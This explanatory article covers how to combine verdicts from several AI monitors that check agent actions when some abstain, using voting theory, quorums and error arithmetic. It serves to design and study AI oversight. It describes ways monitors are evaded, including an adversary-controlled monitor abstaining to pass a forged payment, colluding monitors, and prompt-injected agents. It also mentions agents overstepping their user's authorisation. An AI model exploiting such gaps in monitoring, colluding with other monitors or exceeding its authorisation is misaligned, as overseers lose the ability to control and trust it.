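# How to combine the verdicts of several AI monitors when some of them abstain

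## What a group of monitors decides and what an abstention can mean

An AI monitor is a model, classifier or person that examines an AI system's action or output and returns a verdict on it. Developers use monitors mainly with agents, which are language models that act through software, such as by paying invoices, sending messages, editing code and deleting files. Some of these actions are irreversible, so the monitor checks a proposed action before the agent executes it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier checks shell commands, web requests and other risky steps before they run (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). OpenAI's Codex passes similar requests to a second agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, in which this second agent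 reviewed 720 and denied seven.

People approved or blocked agents' actions before AI monitors did, and in many products they still do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier stopped 89% of them.

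The simplest reason to run several monitors is that each one misses some dangerous commands. A monitor that stops 89% of them lets one in nine through, but if a second monitor missed as many, independently of the first, only about one in 80 would get past both. Monitors can also look at different evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who forges a supplier's invoice e-mail and puts in a new bank account. Three monitors that all read the e-mail fail together. If the first reads the e-mail, the second checks the company's own vendor record and the third checks the supplier's portal, only the first fails. Each monitor also has a remit, the harm types its developers built it to judge, and no single remit covers everything an agent can do wrong.

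Some systems average the monitors' suspicion scores and compare the result with a threshold. Others count verdicts. Each monitor flags an action it judges harmful, clears one it judges acceptable, or abstains, giving no judgment. Abstentions are useful because a model that can only answer yes or no hides the doubtful cases an operator would want to review, as *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) points out. If f of n monitors flag an action, c clear it and a abstain, then f + c + a = n. A rule turns these counts, and sometimes the identities of the monitors behind them, into the ensemble's decision, which is either to block the action (stop it or hold it for review) or to let it through. When no monitor abstains, f determines c. When monitors can abstain, it doesn't, so if two of nine monitors flag an action, the other seven may all have cleared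 it or all have abstained.

### False alarms, misses and the default

A monitor or an ensemble raises a false alarm when it flags or blocks a harmless action, and it makes a miss when it fails to flag or block a harmful one. For a given monitor, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Anthropic has published error rates for its two-stage Claude Code classifier. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no filter with instructions to lean towards blocking. It raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what its user authorised. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

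Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the errors cost. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost L, and let q be the probability that the action is harmful, given everything the monitors returned. Letting the action through costs qL on average, and blocking it costs 1 − q. Blocking is therefore worthwhile when

q > 1 / (1 + L).

The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

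Suppose that one action in a thousand is dangerous. With Claude Code's figures, a flag from the first stage alone raises the probability of danger to only 1.1%, because false alarms on the 999 harmless actions far outnumber the one true detection. Blocking on that flag is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 91 times as bad as a false alarm. If both stages flag the action, the probability is about 17%, and blocking is worthwhile if a miss is five times as bad. Designers can also reduce the harm from false alarms. When Claude Code blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. Wrongly holding a supplier payment does more harm, and if a person has to look into every block, the reviewer's time soon runs short.

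The default is what happens to the action when the rule's condition for a decision is not met. It is easy to overlook, but it determines whether a monitor's silence counts for or against the action. In Zanolini's design, the payment runs only once enough monitors have approved it, so the default is to hold the payment and every silent monitor counts against it. If a rule instead blocks an action only once enough monitors have flagged it, the default is to let the action run, and silence counts in its favour. An abstention rate alone does not show an operator what happened to the cases on which the system abstained, as *READY or Not* (2026) notes of AI agents in business use.

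If every monitor abstains for reasons unrelated to the action, q, the probability that the action is dangerous, stays at its starting value. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, letting the action through is the better default unless a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss may well be that bad for a large, irreversible transfer, but not for reformatting a file. The calculation fails if an attacker can make the monitors abstain, because dangerous actions will then be more common among those cases than among actions overall.

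### Four causes of abstention

By Bayes' rule, a monitor's abstention multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by λ, the rate at which the monitor abstains on harmful actions divided by the rate at which it abstains on harmless ones. An abstention gives no information about harm when λ is 1 and is evidence of harm when λ is above 1. Four causes of abstention produce quite different values of λ.

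A monitor may abstain because the action is outside the scope of what it checks. A scanner for malicious code abstains on honest and fraudulent bank transfers alike, so λ is 1 or close to it. A monitor that doesn't abstain when it should is a greater danger. In *What Can Be Enforced* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations, with false alarms on 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent, it flagged 54%, with false alarms on 10%. A count of votes treats a clear from this classifier the same in both settings, although it divides the odds of harm by about six on the curated set and by only about two on AgentDojo.

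A monitor may abstain because it is unsure. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces this approach, called selective prediction, to work by Chow in 1957. In its simplest form, the monitor abstains when either answer would have a higher expected loss than passing the case on. If a miss has a loss of 10, a false alarm 1 and a referral 0.5, the monitor should clear an action when the probability of harm is below 5%, flag it above 50% and abstain in between. If only 1% of actions are harmful to begin with, an abstention from this monitor is a weak flag, even though it looks neutral. For example, an estimate of 20% multiplies the starting odds of harm by about 25.

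However, monitors do not reliably recognise or report their own doubt. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), a separate model estimates how likely a safety classifier's verdict is to be right, so that the system can withhold doubtful verdicts. For Qwen3Guard, an open classifier, the system could keep only about 36% of verdicts with an error rate of 10% among those kept. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four model judges 150 factual claims with conflicting evidence and allowed them to answer "conflicting". Each judge still picked a side on between 21% and 48% of the claims.

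The monitor may also have refused the task, or returned something that the software could not read. Refusals tend to depend on the subject matter. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used a model to score another model's answers and found that on two of six safety questions it refused to give any score, whatever the answer was. Their software had been dropping these items from the total without notice. Such a refusal indicates that the question is sensitive, but not whether the answer was harmful. Over a mixed stream of actions, refusals can still be evidence of harm, because harmful actions are somewhat more common on sensitive subjects. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful text in harmless words and found that the inputs they wrongly refused were generally more toxic than average.

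Unreadable output differs from a refusal, and *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of model judges, reports the two separately. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), unreadable output came mostly from the smallest of seven models, so it reveals more about the monitor than about the case. A server failure that strikes at random has a λ of exactly 1. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Auto-review*, the system reports a reviewer's timeout separately from a denial and notifies the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe.

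Finally, a monitor may be silent because it is manipulated, meaning that an adversary controls its verdict, including whether it abstains. Suppose a fraudster controls the monitor that compares bank details with the vendor record. It works normally on genuine invoices and returns "not enough information" on the forged one. A false clear would leave a wrong verdict on file for an auditor to find, but an abstention looks like caution. If the overseer could recognise this kind of silence, λ would be very large and the abstention could be treated as a flag. But the adversary can make it look like honest doubt or a crashed server. Distributed computing, the study of systems whose parts may fail or turn hostile, has long allowed for this. Zanolini notes that in the field's classical model, a faulty participant can withhold information as well as lie.

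No single value for an abstention is right in every case. Suppose one of five monitors clears a payment and the other four abstain. If the payment is outside the four monitors' remit, their abstentions should be ignored, because the clear is the only informed verdict. Counting them as suspicion would block nearly every payment, since most actions fall outside most specialists' remits. If the four are unsure, ignoring them discards four weak flags. If they refused, the right treatment depends on what they tend to refuse. If they abstained because a server is down, the ensemble has only one working member. If an adversary controls them, ignoring their abstentions may be what the adversary is counting on.

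A sensible system would record the cause of each abstention, but many do not. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) examines 33 abstentions by an automated fact-checker whose judging model had already been given the decisive passage. In 15 of them, the model had declined to decide. In the other 18, it had reached a verdict, but a rule in the surrounding software had overridden it. The output was the same in both cases. Across the ten judging models compared, such rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one.

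### The Condorcet jury theorem

An early argument for trusting a group over its members is a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right then grows with the number of voters (counting odd numbers only, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

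The gain is large even for mediocre voters. With nine voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when at least five of them are, and the probability of this is

Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) · 0.7^k · 0.3^(9−k) ≈ 0.90,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of nine. Three such voters reach 78% and twenty-five reach 98%.

If one action in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that clears every action is right 99.9% of the time but detects no harmful ones. The assumption that monitors are "better than chance" is therefore useful only if it means that each monitor is right more often than not on harmful actions and also on harmless ones.

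Independence is harder to achieve. Monitors that don't communicate still err on the same cases because they share evidence, training and methods. At the extreme, nine copies of a monitor that is right 70% of the time are together still right only 70% of the time. Measurements on language models also suggest that errors are shared. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (Lago, Castellana and Nemše, 2026) cites one such measurement, an estimate that nine model judges carried about as much information as two independent votes.

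The monitors' errors may well be independent if we look only at cases in which the shared causes are the same, such as payments that come with a forged document. But the monitors may be right less than half the time on forged documents, and the theorem then implies that adding monitors makes the majority less accurate. If nine monitors are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 27% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

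The theorem also assumes that everyone votes, or at least that whether someone votes doesn't depend on which option they favour. Ghalme and Meir (2024) make this point about elections in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, and it applies directly to monitors. Suppose an action is harmful and each monitor has a 70% chance of recognising this. Monitors that recognise the harm flag the action only 40% of the time and otherwise abstain, while those that miss it always clear the action. On average, 28% of the monitors flag the action and 30% clear it, so the wrong verdict leads among the votes cast, and adding monitors makes it more likely to win.

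Monitors can also break independence by colluding, which means coordinating their verdicts towards a wrong decision. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines collusion more generally as secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, though it may be hard to speak of intent with simple AI systems. *What Do Collusion Probes Read* (2026) lists cases in which collusion arose without an instruction, including among AI agents that review each other's work.

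## Mathematical results on how voting rules count an abstention

If nine monitors all return a flag or a clear, "more flags than clears" and "at least five flags" are the same rule. The two can give different results when some monitors abstain. For example, three flags and one clear satisfy the first rule but not the second. A voting rule therefore has to specify both the required share, such as a half or two thirds, and what it is a share of, usually either the votes cast or the whole membership. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, calls these the multiplier and the multiplicand.

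Whether a voting rule requires a fraction of the votes cast or of all members can matter more than the size of the fraction. Suppose that in an assembly of 100 members, 40 vote for a measure, 20 vote against it and 40 abstain. The measure passes if the rule requires two thirds of the votes cast, but fails if it requires a majority of all members, which is 51 votes. The US Senate faced this problem with the Twelfth Amendment, when 22 of its 34 members voted in favour and 10 against. This was more than two thirds of the votes cast but less than two thirds of the membership, which would have been 23, and senators disagreed about which number the Constitution required.

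### Six rules and one set of verdicts

The table applies six rules to nine monitors. In the third column, three monitors flag an action, one clears it and five abstain. In the last column, one of the five abstaining monitors clears the action instead. As before, f is the number of flags, c the number of clears and n the number of monitors. The default is to let the action through.

| Rule | Blocks when | 3 flags, 1 clear, 5 abstain | 3 flags, 2 clears, 4 abstain |
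|---|---|---|---|
| Relative majority | f > c | blocks | blocks |
| Fixed quota of 5 | f ≥ 5 | lets through | lets through |
| Two thirds of those voting | f ≥ ⅔(f + c) | blocks | lets through |
| Two thirds of all members | f ≥ ⅔n | lets through | lets through |
| Relative majority with a participation quorum of 5 | f > c and f + c ≥ 5 | lets through | blocks |
| Relative majority with an approval quorum of 3 | f > c and f ≥ 3 | blocks | blocks |

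A relative majority and a supermajority of those voting both leave abstentions out of the count. With nine monitors, one flag is then enough to block an action if the other eight abstain. A supermajority of all members is a fixed quota, since two thirds of nine monitors is six flags however many abstain. Under a fixed quota on flags, an abstention has the same effect as a clear, because neither adds a flag.

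Vermeule compares requiring a majority of all members to buying insurance. In a 100-member chamber where 51 members make a quorum, 26 members can outvote the 25 others present and pass a measure that 74 of the 100 oppose. Requiring 51 votes in favour prevents this, and the premium is that the majority must then gather 51 votes for everything it wants to pass. With nine monitors, requiring five flags protects against false alarms from a few oversensitive monitors when the rest abstain, but it also causes more misses. If five monitors abstain, the other four cannot block anything, even if they all flag it.

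Quorums are a milder protection against decisions by a few voters. A participation quorum requires enough votes of either kind, and an approval quorum requires enough flags. Referendums in Germany and Hungary combine a relative majority with an approval quorum of a quarter of the electorate. In India's parliament, most constitutional amendments need two thirds of the members present and voting, and a majority of the total membership. Combining an approval quorum with a relative majority differs from a fixed quota only if the quorum is below half the membership. Five flags out of nine always outnumber the clears, so an approval quorum of five is the same as a fixed quota of five.

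### Abstaining and staying away

A monitor that examines an action and returns "no judgment" has done something different from a monitor that has crashed. Laruelle and Valenciano (2010), in *Majorities with a quorum*, build this distinction into a model of parliamentary voting in which each member can vote yes, vote no, attend and abstain, or stay at home. For monitors, let u be the number that explicitly abstain and h the number that return nothing, so that the total number of abstentions is a = u + h. If blocking an action takes the place of passing a bill, the model gives four majorities:

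- simple (relative) majority: f > c
- majority of those present: f > ½(f + c + u)
- majority of non-abstainers: f > ½(f + c + h)
- absolute majority: f > ½n

In the earlier example, three monitors flag, one clears and five are silent. If all five silent monitors explicitly abstain, the flags fall short of a majority of those present (three of nine) but are a majority of non-abstainers (three of four), so only the second rule blocks. If all five have crashed, only the first rule blocks. The flags are then three of the four monitors present, but only three of nine non-abstainers, because the second rule counts a missing monitor as a clear.

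Laruelle and Valenciano know of no parliament that uses the majority of non-abstainers, but they recommend it because it has a built-in quorum. The rule blocks an action when f > ½(f + c + h), which is the same as f > c + h. Then f + u > c + h too, and since these four numbers add up to n, f + u > n/2. So the rule blocks an action only if more than half of the monitors flagged it or explicitly abstained.

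The idea is more useful for AI oversight if the monitors vote on whether to allow an action. The operator would then require clears to outnumber flags and missing monitors combined. A "no judgment" would not be counted, while an outage would count against the action. No action could run while half or more of the monitors were offline. The rule depends on the software correctly distinguishing abstentions from outages, and a manipulated monitor could abstain or go offline, whichever helped the adversary.

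### When a clear causes a block

Under the participation quorum in the table, three flags and one clear make four votes, one short of the required five, so the vote doesn't count and the action runs. If a fifth monitor also clears the action, its vote meets the quorum, three flags beat two clears, and the system blocks the action.

This violates monotonicity. If verdicts are ordered from clear through abstain to flag, a rule is monotone when moving a monitor's verdict towards "flag" never turns a block into a pass. Laruelle and Valenciano require a version of this for any sound rule, and therefore reject quorums that count only yes and no votes. The US House of Representatives had such a quorum until 1890. Members of the minority could sit in the chamber, refuse to answer the roll call and leave the House unable to act. Speaker Thomas Reed ended this by counting silent members as present,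 as Vermeule recounts.

Reed's solution counts everyone present toward the quorum, so members can no longer defeat it by abstaining in the chamber, but they can still defeat it by staying away. Suppose the five silent monitors have all crashed, leaving four present. If one of the crashed monitors comes back online and clears the action, it completes the quorum and causes the action to be blocked, just as before.

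A fixed quota on flags cannot fail in this way. The rule blocks an action exactly when the number of flags, f, is at least the quota, k. When a monitor's verdict moves towards "clear", f either stays the same (if the monitor had abstained) or falls by one (if it had flagged the action), so an action that passed before still passes. When a verdict moves towards "flag", f stays the same or rises, so an action that was blocked before is still blocked.

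An approval quorum is safe for a similar reason. Moving a verdict towards "flag" never turns f ≥ k or f > c from true to false, so the same holds for a rule that requires both conditions. A participation quorum is not safe, because moving a verdict from "abstain" to "clear" can make its condition f + c ≥ m true, where m is the required number of votes. The extra clear changes the result to "flag" whenever the vote was one short of the quorum and flags led by at least two.

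Voting theorists call it a no-show paradox when voters get a result they like better by not voting. According to *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (Mohsin, 2026), Fishburn and Brams first studied it in elections with several candidates. *The voter who wasn't there* (Côrte-Real and Pereira, 2002) found that turnout requirements produce it even in a yes-or-no vote.

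A monitor's vote to clear an action can cause the action to be blocked, and this need not be rare. Suppose that eight monitors each independently flag an action with probability 0.3, clear it with probability 0.2 and abstain with probability 0.5, and that a ninth judges the action harmless. With a participation quorum of five, a clear from the ninth monitor causes a block if the other eight have split 4–0 or 3–1 in favor of flagging, which happens 13.0% of the time. It prevents a block if they have split 3–2 or 4–3, which happens 8.5% of the time, so the action is less likely to be blocked if the ninth monitor abstains.

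*Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* (Maniquet and Morelli, 2013) makes the same comparison for referendums in which nobody knows exactly how many people will vote. A tied vote keeps the status quo. A supporter of the status quo who votes may therefore save it by creating a tie when the reform is one vote ahead, or may supply the last vote the reform needs to reach a quorum. However many people are on each side, it is an equilibrium for every supporter of the status quo to abstain, because if all the other supporters abstain, a single vote against the reform can complete the quorum but cannot create a tie.

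A turnout quorum can produce two kinds of wrong result. A reform with majority support can fail because too few people vote, and a reform can pass even though more people oppose it than support it. Suppose the quorum is 30% of the electorate, 35% want the reform and 45% oppose it. If the opponents all stay at home, hoping to keep turnout below the quorum, the 35% reach it on their own and the reform passes. With an approval quorum of 30%, the opponents lose nothing by voting, so they vote and defeat the reform.

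Maniquet and Morelli conclude that an approval quorum does better than a participation quorum even when the designer's aim is broad participation. Their argument depends on how voters behave, and they point out that the two kinds of quorum become hard to tell apart in models where parties mobilise their supporters. Herrera and Mattozzi use a group model of this kind in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* and find that a participation quorum can itself reduce turnout below the level it requires.

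Most monitors do not choose their verdicts strategically, and the evidence of deliberate abstention comes from human voters. But the failure of monotonicity does harm even if no monitor votes strategically. Under a participation quorum, improving a monitor so that it correctly clears harmless actions on which it used to abstain can increase the number of false alarms.

### Two quotas that differ only in their default

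With nine monitors, the rule "block at 3 flags" lets an action through unless at least three monitors flag it, and the rule "allow at 7 clears" blocks an action unless at least seven monitors clear it. If all nine monitors vote, the two rules always agree, even though the first looks lenient and the second strict. Three or more flags leave at most six clears, so both rules block the action. Two or fewer flags leave at least seven clears, so both allow it.

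With nine monitors, the rules "block at 3 flags" and "allow at 7 clears" can disagree only when some monitors abstain. An action with two flags and seven clears passes under both rules. An action with two flags and seven abstentions passes under "block at 3 flags" but not under "allow at 7 clears". There are 55 ways to divide nine monitors between flags, clears and abstentions. Both rules block the action in 28 of them and allow it in six. In the remaining 21, neither quota is reached, so "block at 3 flags" lets the action through and "allow at 7 clears" blocks it. The reverse disagreement would take three flags and seven clears, which is impossible with nine monitors.

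For any number of monitors n, "block at k flags" and "allow at n − k + 1 clears" give the same result whenever every monitor votes. With nine monitors, "block at 3 flags" counts an abstention as a clear, while "allow at 7 clears" counts it as a flag, since it blocks whenever flags and abstentions together reach three. Laruelle and Valenciano call a limit on the number of no votes a rejection quorum and describe it as the mirror image of an approval quorum.

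Choosing between the two rules therefore means choosing a default, which the formal theory usually takes as given. Laruelle and Valenciano, for example, require a sound rule to reject a proposal if nobody votes yes. Nine abstentions would then let an action through if the proposal is to block it, but stop the action if the proposal is to allow it. In a parliament, the default is existing law, but with an AI agent, someone has to decide whether the default is to act or to wait.

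Each default causes errors, and how often depends on how often the monitors abstain. Suppose an action is harmless and each monitor independently clears it 70% of the time and otherwise abstains. "Block at 3 flags" never stops the action, but "allow at 7 clears" stops it 54% of the time. If each monitor abstains only 10% of the time, "allow at 7 clears" stops it 5% of the time. Now suppose the action is harmful and each monitor independently flags it 40% of the time and otherwise abstains. "Allow at 7 clears" always stops it, but "block at 3 flags" lets it through 23% of the time.

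A vote-counting formula can't determine which drawback is worth accepting. Côrte-Real and Pereira prove a similar result for referendums: if people can abstain, no voting rule guarantees a representative outcome without assumptions about what the abstainers want. They recommend that designers first decide how to interpret an abstention and then derive the rule from that. For monitors, the interpretation depends on why they abstain. If abstentions are mostly evidence of harm, "allow at 7 clears" errs in the right direction. If most come from specialists reviewing actions outside their remits, neither quota makes good use of the few informed verdicts.

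An operator can also keep both quotas and handle the cases between them differently, such as by asking a person or waiting for more verdicts. An operator who waits has to decide how long.

### Quorums as inference about missing votes

*Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026) offers a statistical justification for quorums, whereas their defenders usually appeal to legitimacy. It treats the votes cast so far as a sample from which to learn about the people who have not voted yet.

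In the model, an odd number N of voters each have a fixed preference for or against a proposal. Before any votes arrive, every number of supporters from 0 to N is equally likely. Votes arrive over a series of dates in batches of random size, and supporters and opponents tend to vote equally early. On each date, a planner either adopts the side that is ahead or waits until the next date, which reduces the planner's payoff by κ. The planner receives a reward R if the decision matches the majority of all N voters.

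For monitors, let a "vote" be a verdict that has not necessarily arrived yet. After f flags and c clears, the probability that a majority of all N monitors would flag the action is

Σ (m > N/2) C(m, f) · C(N − m, c) / C(N + 1, f + c + 1),

where the sum runs over the possible totals m of monitors that would flag it. With three flags and one clear from nine monitors, this comes to 90%. A further clear reduces it to 74%. Yet at that very point the participation quorum of five switches from letting the action through to blocking it. The quorum also discards a 4–0 vote, after which the probability is 99.6%. On this model, then, a fixed participation quorum is a poor test of whether the votes are sufficient, because it takes no account of how one-sided they are.

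The formula also shows why the lead a planner should require depends on turnout. When flags lead by two, the probability that a majority of the nine would flag the action is 92% at 2–0, 90% at 3–1, 92% at 4–2 and 100% at 5–3. As more votes come in, a lead of two becomes a smaller share of them and could more easily be due to chance. But the number of voters who could still overturn it also shrinks, and eventually this effect outweighs the first. Bhatt and colleagues find the same pattern in larger electorates, where the required lead is small at low turnout, largest in the middle and small again near full turnout. They prove that the best policy always sets a required lead for each combination of turnout and date, and that this lead is zero once everyone has voted.

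Waiting is worthwhile only if more votes are likely to arrive, so the lead required to stop depends on the date. The required lead is higher when a correct decision is worth more relative to the cost of delay, and lower when the planner expects fewer votes on every future date. If the expected number of votes never rises from one date to the next, the required lead for a given turnout never increases as the deadline approaches, but it can increase if the planner expects a late rush. In one example with seven voters and three dates, the planner expects one vote on each of the first two dates and five on the last. If the tally is 3–1, the planner should stop on the first date but wait on the second, because most of the missing votes are expected on the next date.

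The exact thresholds have no simple formula, but Bhatt and colleagues derive an approximation for large electorates and high stakes. Let d be the current lead, s the number of votes so far, S the forecast of final turnout and ρ = R/κ the value of a correct decision relative to one period's delay. The planner should stop when

(d/s)² / (1/s − 1/S) ≥ 2 log ρ − 2 log log ρ.

The numerator is the squared lead divided by the number of votes cast. The denominator measures the uncertainty that further voting could still remove. If S is 159 and ρ is 100,000, the right-hand side is about 18. With a lead of 20, the left-hand side is 11 after 100 votes, so the planner should wait. After 150 votes it is 47, so the planner should stop. Since ρ is hard to estimate, the planner can instead set a maximum acceptable probability of adopting the minority's preference. The rule then requires less confidence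 as the deadline nears.

Bhatt and colleagues tested this version on Polkadot, a blockchain whose token holders vote on software changes and spending. Two of the three researchers work at Parity Technologies, which develops software for Polkadot. Polkadot already lets a proposal pass early if it has enough approval and turnout, and both requirements fall over a 28-day voting period. The researchers fitted their rule to the earlier half of a cleaned set of 952 referendums from 2023 to 2025, then replayed the votes in the later half. With a tolerance of 2%, the rule decided the median referendum on day 10.8, after 60% of the eventual voters had taken part, and saved a median of 15 days. In 1.7% of cases, its decision differed from the majority at the deadline. With a tolerance of 10%, it saved 22 days but differed in 11.6% of cases.

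The 1.7% includes only errors from stopping early. Bhatt and colleagues give each account one vote, while Polkadot weights votes by tokens and by how long their owners agree to lock them. The two methods produce different winners in roughly 17% of referendums. Bhatt and colleagues also set the electorate at 496 accounts, the highest turnout in the earlier half of the data. The test is therefore good evidence about late voters but not about the many token holders who never vote.

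The model justifies a quorum only as a reason to wait for more verdicts. At the deadline, the planner adopts whichever side is ahead, however few have voted, so the rule becomes a relative majority. If the monitors' abstentions are final and no more verdicts can arrive, the model does not support a quorum that discards the vote and falls back on a default. A default might still be right because a miss does more harm than a false alarm, but the model treats the two errors as equally bad. It also estimates the verdict most monitors would give, not whether the action is harmful.

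Bhatt and colleagues stress that the inference works only if supporters and opponents arrive at similar rates. Monitors may well violate this condition, because a scanner can flag a file at the first suspicious line of code but has to read the whole file before clearing it. Early verdicts will then contain too many flags, and a system that stops on an early lead will raise too many false alarms.

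For elections, the researchers suggest inviting randomly chosen groups to vote in turn, so that the order of voting is unrelated to voters' preferences. An operator can easily do this with monitors by calling them in random order, waiting for each one to finish, and stopping once the lead is large enough. This removes the bias towards fast verdicts and avoids running the remaining monitors, but the result is still biased when monitors that detect a harmful action abstain more often than those that miss it.

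## Mathematical results on monitors with different remits and on vetoes

Suppose an agent orders a DNA sequence from a laboratory supplier, and only one of nine monitors can judge whether the sequence is dangerous. This biosecurity monitor flags the order, and the other eight, which look for fraud, malicious code and other harms, abstain. An absolute majority requires five flags, so the order goes through however good the biosecurity monitor is. A relative majority counts only the monitors that vote, so the biosecurity monitor decides alone and the order is blocked by one vote to none.

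It keeps that control only if the others abstain. If two of them clear the order because they find no fraud or malicious code in it, the flag loses by two to one. A quorum doesn't help either, because with specialist monitors a single vote may be all the operator can expect, and any approval quorum above one makes that vote useless.

Operators also have to find out what each monitor can judge. *What Can Be Enforced* tested general language models as judges on the four kinds of task in AgentDojo, measuring how often a judge rates a violation as more suspicious than a harmless case. Random guessing would score 0.5. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.55 on banking tasks and 0.76 on tasks in Slack, a messaging program. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.88 on banking and 0.64 on Slack. These figures are rough because each kind of task included only 5 to 14 attacks, but a monitor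 accurate enough to vote on payments may not be accurate enough to vote on messages.

### Voting separately on each harm type

In a pooled vote, a fraud monitor's clear counts against a biosecurity monitor's flag, even though the absence of fraud is no evidence that a DNA sequence is harmless. An operator can instead hold a separate vote for each type of harm among the monitors that cover it, and block the action if any of these votes favours flagging it.

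Suppose nine monitors cover three harm types, with three monitors for each. Two fraud monitors flag a payment and the third clears it, while the other six clear it because they detect no harm of their own type. If all nine votes are pooled, the payment goes through by 7–2. If each group votes separately, the fraud monitors block it by 2–1. A pooled vote decided by relative majority would also have blocked it if the other six had abstained, so separate voting helps most when monitors fail to abstain outside their remits.

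The system must decide which votes to hold. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) presents RouteGuard, in which a router identifies the relevant types of threat and sends the input to the specialist monitors for those types. In the accompanying benchmark, 35.17% of the unsafe examples fall under several categories, and a router that picked only one category would miss part of the harm in each of these. Overlap also gives the system more than one chance to catch an action. If the router recognises each relevant harm type 90% of the time, the specialist then flags it 90% of the time, and all errors are independent, the system catches 81% of actions with one type of harm and 96% of those with two.

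*GLiGuard* (2026) uses one model to judge whether a text is safe, predict its harm categories and, for prompts, identify any jailbreak strategy (a technique for getting a model to ignore its safety rules). Fixed rules let the specific predictions override the general safety verdict. A general verdict helps catch harms that fit no category, which a system of specialists alone would let through.

The price of separate votes is more false alarms. If ten harm-type votes each raise false alarms on 1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, the probability that at least one of them blocks a harmless action is

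1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

The operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per vote to bring the total down to 1%. Even 1% may be optimistic for a single monitor. Llama Guard 3 raised false alarms on 9% of harmless cases in its own field, and ten independent votes at that rate would block 61% of harmless actions.

Suppose again that one action in a thousand is harmful, and that the vote on the relevant harm type catches 90% of harmful actions. With ten votes that each have a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 0.9% of the blocked actions are harmful. Blocking them all is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 105 times as bad as a false alarm.

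The total false-alarm rate is lower if the votes tend to raise false alarms on the same actions, and it falls to 1% if they always do. A router also reduces it. If the router opens only two of the ten votes on a typical harmless action, the probability of a false alarm is 2%. The operator can also assign several monitors to each harm type. If three monitors each raise false alarms on 1% of harmless actions and miss 10% of harmful ones, a vote of two out of three reduces these rates to 0.03% and 2.8%, and ten such votes together raise false alarms on 0.3% of harmless actions. But this takes thirty monitors and assumes independent errors, which is doubtful for monitors trained to detect the same harm. How many monitors each harm type needs also depends on how many an adversary might control.

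### The discursive dilemma

Separate harm-type votes apply a policy with an "or" in it: block if the action is fraudulent, or malicious code, or a biological danger. Other policies contain an "and". Suppose that a company wants to block an action only if it is both unauthorised and destructive. An agent may then delete a file with permission, or read one without it. Three monitors examine a command and judge both conditions:

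| Monitor | Unauthorised? | Destructive? | Block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the operator takes a majority vote on each condition and then applies the policy, the system blocks the command. If each monitor applies the policy and the operator takes a majority vote on their conclusions, the command runs. Each monitor's conclusion follows from its own judgments, but the majority's three answers contradict one another.

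Theorists call this the discursive dilemma and study it in a field called judgment aggregation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the modern work to Kornhauser and Sager, who described the problem in courts in 1986. In their example, three judges must decide whether a contract forbade an action and whether the defendant took it. Designers of model panels must also choose whether the panel votes on each component or on the overall verdict. Lago and colleagues have each model combine its own judgments into one vote before they count the votes, and they point out that taking a majority on each component first is generally a different mechanism.

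Under an "and" policy, voting on the conditions blocks every action that voting on the conclusion would block, and sometimes more. If most monitors consider an action both unauthorised and destructive, most consider it unauthorised and most consider it destructive. The reverse is not always true, as the table shows. Suppose each of three monitors judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If a command is both unauthorised and destructive, voting on the conditions blocks it 80% of the time and voting on the conclusion blocks it 70% of the time. If it is unauthorised but not destructive, voting on the conditions wrongly blocks it 9.3% of the time and voting on the conclusion 6.9%. Voting on the conditions is therefore better when misses are much worse than false alarms.

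Under an "or" policy, which blocks an action if any one ground for objection is upheld, separate votes on each ground can allow an action that every monitor would block. Suppose three general-purpose monitors examine an action, and one flags it as fraud, another as malicious code and the third as a breach of privacy. Each vote fails by 2–1, so the action runs. An operator who holds separate votes among monitors with overlapping remits should therefore also count how many monitors object on any ground.

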